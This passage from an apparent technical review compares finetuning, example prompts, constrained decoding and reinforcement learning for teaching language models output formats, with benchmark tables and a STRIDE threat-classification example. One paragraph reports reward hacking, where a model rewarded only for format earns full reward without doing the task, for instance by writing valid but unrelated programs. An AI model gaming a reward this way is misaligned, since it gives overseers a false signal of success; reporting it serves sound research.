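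In the card game, varied prompts worked only when the arithmetic stayed familiar. Llama's success rate rose from 0% to 64% when face cards were worth 5, and to 72% when they were worth 7. Under the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, Qwen scored 7% and Llama 6% after training with varied prompts but no reasoning. Both models did just as badly on hands with numbers from 14 to 19. Adding reasoning to the training solutions, even with a fixed prompt, raised both models to 86% on the 11-12-13 rule. The arithmetic therefore seems to have been the main obstacle under that rule, although Lin and colleagues present varied prompts as the solution to the earlier failures.

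### The source and amount of finetuning data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also question the comparison, because reinforcement learning in their setup uses eight attempted solutions to each problem, while finetuning would normally use one. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and finetuning on one correct solution per problem gave a lower average.

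The gap almost closed when Hou and colleagues finetuned on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. It disappeared when they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, which may still contain useful steps. At this size, a mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3 14B did better than reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the effect of size to rare solution methods, which appear more often in larger datasets.

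This experiment tests whether skill in mathematics carries over to other subjects. The required output form stays the same, but format may still have affected the scores. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the pretrained model scored 9.2%, a model finetuned on one Qwen3 14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Random guessing would give roughly 10%, so the 1.1% score suggests that many replies had no extractable option. Without a count of parse failures, it is hard to tell how much of the 45.7% reflects better reasoning.

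Other reviews of the dispute also point to training conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning and that other studies trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it can apply new ones more widely. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also treats poor generalization as a possible result of unfavourable conditions, not necessarily an inherent limit. The Sokoban results support this view for output forms, since changing only the training prompts raised Qwen from 0% to 89% with numbered moves.

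### What varied training can repair

Training with varied names teaches a model to take the names from the prompt, but it may not teach the model to give a different kind of reply. Every Sokoban prompt asked for one of four moves, so a model could pass all the tests by writing one of the four names listed. A STRIDE model trained in the same way might use new label names correctly but still give a label when an engineer asks for an explanation.

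Training on two different forms gives only partial protection. When Wang and colleagues trained mT5 on the true-or-false task and French translation together, it scored 15.8 on TriviaQA, close to the pretrained model's 17.6, but only 0.4 on summaries and 0.9 on translation into German. Training on the same two tasks with the two-stage method raised the summary score to 4.5 and the German translation score to 18.8.

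When a model is trained on many forms, how well it handles a new request depends on how far that request is from the trained ones. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The models improved on unseen tasks in related domains, and some of the benefit carried over to summarization. But they could fail to follow a completely different prompt when the texts came from a familiar domain. For example, a model trained to sort threats by STRIDE category might keep doing so when asked how urgent each threat is. Mixing in general instruction training reduced these failures and kept the benefits.

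Training on format instructions can also narrow the range of instructions a model follows well. *StateWise* (2026) describes an 8B model trained on 12 families of formatting rules that users could introduce and later withdraw. Its accuracy fell by 6.5 points on IFEval, where most instruction types lay outside those 12 families. Averaging the trained weights equally with the starting model's reduced the drop to 1.9 points. Ahn and colleagues measured drops on their own JSON test, which shows that supplying a schema with every training example does not guarantee that a model will follow new schemas.

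The best results in preserving other forms come from practising them during finetuning. In the InstructReplay method, the starting model first answers 9,600 general instructions. Finetuning then combines the ordinary loss on the new task with a penalty for changing the token probabilities in those saved answers:

loss = task loss + 0.25 × average over h of Σ_w p₀(w | h) log [p₀(w | h) / p(w | h)]

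Here h is the text up to some point in a saved answer, w is a possible next token, p₀ is the starting model's probability and p is the finetuned model's. The penalty is zero if the two models agree. The average loss of accuracy on five general benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts as well as before.

Shi and colleagues found that the choice of text for the penalty mattered most. IFEval accuracy still fell by 43 points when they applied the penalty to the short factual answers themselves, by 14 points when they applied it to text the model generated without a chat prompt, and by about 3 points when they applied it to answers to general instructions. Using the model's own answers also helped. In a simpler version that trained directly on the saved answers, replacing them with answers from the instruction dataset increased the average drop from 3.1 to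 7.5 points.

A developer whose software only needs the six STRIDE labels can ignore format specialization. If the same model also has to write explanations, the developer can vary the label names, mix general instructions into the training data, and test the model on formats left out of training. A simpler option with LoRA is to leave out the added matrices for other requests. This restores the starting model exactly, but those requests then gain nothing from the finetuning.

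## Comparisons with prompting, constrained decoding and reinforcement learning

Constrained decoding and examples in the prompt can produce a required format without changing a model's weights, so a developer can ask for a label in one request and an explanation in the next. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but it can teach a format without example answers if a program can check each reply.

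### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can show the required form through a few solved examples. For the payroll threat, the prompt might first give two other threats, each followed by a bare label. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such examples in six models that accept audio as well as text. The models transcribed speech, identified a speaker's emotion or gender, or answered questions about a recording. Each prompt also set a format, such as all capitals, JSON or a fixed opening phrase, or told the model to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed these instructions.

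| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and one example | Instruction, average for one to eight examples | Examples without the format instruction, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 89.9 |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 78.8 |
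| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement from adding examples came from the first one. It almost eliminated format failures in Phi-4-Multimodal, but Qwen2-Audio levelled off near 57% however many examples it received. Examples worked much better with a written instruction than in place of one. With one example and no format instruction, DeSTA2.5-Audio complied only 33.8% of the time, probably because one answer doesn't show which of its features are required.

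The examples barely changed how well the models performed the tasks. Piao and colleagues shuffled the labels in the examples and found that the models used the examples mainly to pick up the permitted labels and the format. Finetuning also teaches these first, as the mT5 experiment with shuffled answers showed. Text models may respond differently to examples. In the threat-classification tests by Pourhanifeh and colleagues, examples made the two smallest Llama models less compliant when the prompt used the chat template.

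Examples in the prompt need no training, but the model has to process them in every request. Four examples of 100 tokens each add 400 million tokens over a million requests, so finetuning can become cheaper for a task that runs often enough.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is stricter than any prompt. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If x is the text so far and w a possible next token, the new probability is

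p_masked(w | x) = p(w | x) · valid(w | x) / Σᵥ p(v | x) · valid(v | x)

where valid is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. The sum in the denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier payroll example, the model usually began its reply with "This" or "The". Permitting only the six STRIDE labels changes the first step as follows.

| First token | Original probability | After masking |
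|---|---|---|
| "This" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Information" | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| "Tampering" | 0.10 | 0.33 |

After "Information", the only permitted token is "disclosure", and then the model must stop. Greedy decoding therefore returns the correct bare label. Sampling returns "Tampering" a third of the time, although wrong answers had only 10% of the original probability, because the mask removed the sentences that began with "This" and "The", all of which had the right content.

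Some researchers prefer to keep the model's relative probabilities for complete outputs, an approach called grammar-aligned decoding:

p_aligned(y) ∝ p(y) if y is a permitted output, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the complete labels had probabilities of 0.05 for "Information disclosure" and 0.07 for "Tampering", so the right label would get only 0.05/0.12, or 42%. This method stays closer to the model's original relative probabilities for bare labels, but here those probabilities are misleading because the model tended to add an explanation after the right label and stop after the wrong one.

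Constrained decoding requires modest extra computation with current software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that a JSON constraint slowed two 8B models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, although Verma had expected a factor of at least 2. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two software packages on five small models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

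### Valid but wrong answers

A mask guarantees the form of a finished reply but not its content. Verma tested this with tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model names the right function with the right arguments. For Qwen3-8B, a schema constraint raised the share of valid calls from 0.845 to 1.000, while accuracy rose only from 0.520 to 0.575. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and the constraint left their accuracy unchanged at 0.555 and 0.545.

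If the constraint did not affect Qwen's already valid calls, about 35% of the newly valid calls were correct (0.055/0.155), compared with 62% of those that were valid without it (0.520/0.845). Format failures were therefore more common on requests that the model was also more likely to get wrong. Most of the repaired calls were still wrong, but a format check would no longer catch them.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found a larger problem in three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Ray gave the models short tasks in arithmetic, logic and similar areas, and either requested JSON in the prompt or enforced it with a mask.

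| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answers, including those in invalid JSON | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers in valid JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong replies | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of replies that were both correct and usable by software fell by only one percentage point, because many of the right answers lost under the mask had been in invalid JSON anyway. The greater practical harm is that a program could detect fewer of the failures. Without the mask, 38.5% of replies were invalid, and a program could have rejected or retried them.

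In another test, Ray asked Qwen2.5 1.5B to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All replies were valid with or without the mask, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with it on. All 104 failures had a wrong duration. In one, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, an error that a calendar program would accept. Since one field accounts for all the failures, the size of the drop may be specific to this schema. Accuracy stayed at 91.5% when the model answered unconstrained and ordinary software then formatted its answer.

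The mask sometimes improves accuracy. In Ray's main test, it helped SmolLM2 1.7B, which was poor at writing JSON unaided. Chavan also found improvements on 14 tasks, most of which involved writing JSON to a schema or copying facts from a text. The mask made every reply valid for all five models and raised Llama 3.2 1B's content score from 0.771 to 0.986 with XGrammar. Many of the original errors were formatting errors, such as a price written as text instead of a number, and the mask corrected all of them.

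The remaining errors had a different cause. One task required a web search and an email, but Qwen3 0.6B called only the search tool, and the schema allowed a single call. Llama 3.2 1B called both tools but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the email body. That reply got a perfect score because the scorer checked only that the required fields were present.

The two studies are compatible if the mask helps when the model already has the answer and only needs to format it, but hurts when the model needs to generate more text to work the answer out. Threat classification could involve either case. The mask does little harm if the model already identifies unencrypted salary records as information disclosure. If it would have written "Eavesdropping", the mask forces it to choose one of the six labels, and the output no longer shows that the model was uncertain which applied.

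### The accuracy cost of asking for a format

Asking for JSON also changes the prompt, so the prompt as well as the mask could lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents). The reasoning tasks were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). All four formats had a field for reasoning before the answer.

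The researchers scored content leniently, using a model judge for MATH-500. Their original scoring program had measured an average loss of 10.1 points, compared with 6.6 points with the judge, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from scoring.

The table shows average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks without a required format, and the change in percentage points when the prompt specified one.

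| Model | No format | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
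| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues tested the six open-weight models on every task in every format, with and without a mask, and compared the results with the models' free-form replies. Of these 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. At their 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Significant losses were most consistent on MATH-500, appearing in 40 of 48 comparisons. On GPQA, only 7 of 48 showed a significant change in either direction.

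Most of the accuracy loss came from the prompt. The researchers tested 72 combinations in which only the mask changed. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the change was already there without the mask. Across the open-weight models, the mask raised format compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form replies were 61.5% accurate. Compliance probably stayed below 100% because some replies reached the length limit before they were finished.

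Lee and colleagues suggest that asking for a format leads models to write out less of their reasoning. The formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. This is a correlation, and the same pattern appeared with and without the mask.

Asking for LaTeX also lowered writing quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points in the five models tested, and removing the markup before grading made little difference.

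The newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from training on structured output, other training or the size of the models. The resistance can be limited to some formats. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 2.2 points with a mask for JSON but fell by 59.4 points with a mask for XML, where it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

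Verma reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause, using 200 school math problems from GSM8K.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of these models, but enforcing it lowered Llama's score by more than 25 points. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, and asking for JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points on MATH-500 but raised it by 4.2 on GSM8K. GSM8K problems need fewer steps, so shorter reasoning may do less harm there. Both the request and the mask can reduce accuracy, so a developer has to measure their effects on the intended model and task.

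Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting the model answer freely, then asking it in a second request to put that answer into the required format. Compared with formatted replies in one step, this two-step method significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2, but it uses about twice as many tokens and takes longer. Turning on the model's thinking mode improved 43 combinations but worsened 11, and it did not help with writing.

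On GPQA, four of the six open-weight models scored between 4 and 8 points higher with the two-step method than with free-form answers. Reformatting alone shouldn't improve an answer, so the second request may have led the models to finish or reconsider their answers, or made the answers easier to extract.

### Reinforcement learning with a format reward

Because reinforcement learning scores complete replies, it can reward properties that no single token determines. *REFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a program that gave a reply +1 for the right format and −1 otherwise, and penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

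One of their tasks was to divide a transcript into captions with at most 42 characters per line and two lines per block. Another was to tag the names of people, places and organizations. The table shows Llama 3 8B's format compliance in percent and its F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Captions: compliance | Captions: F1 | Names: compliance | Names: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 47.3 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
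| Finetuning | 38.2 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Format reward | 99.8 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 92.6 |
| Finetuning, then format reward | 75.5 | 61.6 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

Finetuning was enough for the tags, but most captions still violated the limits, probably because meeting a line limit requires counting characters and the finetuning loss does not measure the count. The format reward solved that problem but made the placement of breaks worse. Combining the two methods kept most of the quality of finetuning and roughly doubled its compliance.

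A model rewarded only for format can also earn the full reward without doing the task. In the payroll task, it could answer "Tampering" to every threat. Yao and colleagues saw something similar with a programming language for chemical experiments. Training raised the share of programs that compiled from 13.3% to 52.6%, but in the example they examined, the model had written a short, valid program unrelated to the instructions.

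Newer rewards usually combine format with content. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of structured output from images, describes this one:

reward = −0.1 if the reply is not valid JSON, and α · m² otherwise

Here m is the share of fields with the right value, and α is 1.0 if the reply fits the schema and 0.8 if it does not. A reply with 80% of its fields right earns 0.64 if it fits the schema and 0.512 if it doesn't. One that fits but has only 70% right earns 0.49, so fitting the schema doesn't make up for the extra wrong values. Training with this reward still improved schema compliance much more than field accuracy. *SO-Bench* suggests that the 3B model had little left to learn from its own replies and would learn more from those of stronger models, which is an argument for finetuning.

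Other results favour reinforcement learning for format compliance. *RL-Struct* (2025) reports that 85.4% of replies to math problems had the required JSON structure after reinforcement learning, compared with 58.2% after finetuning and 25.5% before training. Finetuning did much better than 58% in most of the extraction studies described earlier, so the advantage may not be as large for extraction. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) tests a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On a set of fairly complex schemas, reinforcement learning raised the model's compliance from 60.6% to 69.4%, and an improved method raised it to 81.1%.

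Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate many replies to each prompt. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on math, and each run used eight high-end GPUs for two to four days, though they note that faster generation software would have helped. Reinforcement learning also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Chu and colleagues had to finetune theirs before a program could extract any answers to reward.

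### When a gain in format looks like a gain in reasoning

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a program that extracts the final answer, so a reward for correctness also rewards the format. Butt and colleagues gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the required box, and 0 for anything else. After training, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.9% to 84.0%.

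The model already knew some school math before training, and the researchers attribute its low starting score to the format of its replies. In their example, the untrained model correctly calculated that a seller had sold 72 clips, then invented another user's question and answered that too, which broke the scoring program. Training taught it to stop after its own answer. When they sampled 32 replies per problem from the untrained model, at least one was marked correct for 95.1% of problems. They did not score the untrained replies in a way that overlooked format errors, so it is unclear how much of the 75-point gain came from format.

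Experiments with a format-only reward give a better estimate of how much of reinforcement learning's gain comes from format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a result in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting anything in a box raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format-only reward matched a correctness reward for about 15 training steps and accounted for roughly 85% of the improvement in that phase. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved, while the model trained on correctness kept improving.

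*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features, patterns of activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of text. About 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, and the formatting changes came first. When training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy under tolerant scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that format can't explain.

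Two other studies found gains beyond format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that accuracy closely followed the number of boxed answers, but kept rising on some benchmarks after most answers were boxed. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), models rewarded for being confident in their replies generally outperformed models rewarded only for format. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change the output form quickly and the content more slowly, as finetuning does. After a short training run, it is easy to mistake a higher score for better reasoning when the model has mostly learned where to put the answer.

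### When finetuning is worth its cost

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested whether finetuning is still needed when the output format is guaranteed. They used a typed decision model called Jev, which takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each, so it can't give a descriptive answer. They compared its scores on 46 test sets with those of the specialized models from 24 published papers.

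Without training on the tasks, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300 labels. Jev matched the published method on only 4 of the 38 test sets where that method was trained on the paper's own labelled data.

The researchers judged that the most common reason for a lower score was a labelling convention that the label's name did not reveal. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, while Jev applied the label by its literal meaning. The same problem could occur with STRIDE. A security team may have its own rule for classifying an elevation of privilege that leads to tampering, and a model can learn that rule from labelled threats even if nobody has written it down.

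Šuppa and Kopčan then used 500 labelled examples per task, plus a validation set, to see how much of the gap they could close. Finetuning a 27B Qwen model with LoRA closed a median of 97%. Automatically rewriting Jev's questions and calibrating its answers closed 72%, at a median cost of $1.66 per search, and did not require owning a GPU. Finetuning smaller, older models such as RoBERTa closed 59%. Finetuning a large model is therefore worth the cost when closing the rest of the gap matters, but a good prompt may be enough for simple labels.

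Finetuning and constrained decoding also work well together. The table continues the made-up payroll example and shows how often sampling would return the correct bare label, given the probabilities before and after finetuning.

| Model | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 5% | 67% |
| After finetuning, form learned | 64% | 66% |
| After finetuning, form and choice of label learned | 88% | 92% |

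A mask that blocks tokens that would break the format works about as well on the original model as finetuning that teaches only the format. A developer who needs only the correct format can therefore skip the training. Once finetuning has also improved the choice of label, the mask removes the few remaining format failures and rarely has to block the model's most likely token. Similarly, in the STAGE experiments, constrained decoding improved only the format of the original model's replies, while finetuning on suitable data also improved the values.

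The mask should permit the form that the model learned. If a model has learned to write "Information disclosure" and the mask allows only the numbers 1 to 6, the software rescales the small probabilities that the model gives those numbers, and the result may have little to do with the threat. GPT-5.4 nano's collapse under the XML mask may be an example, since Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output focused on JSON. A developer who needs numbers can let the finetuned model write the label and then convert it with ordinary software.
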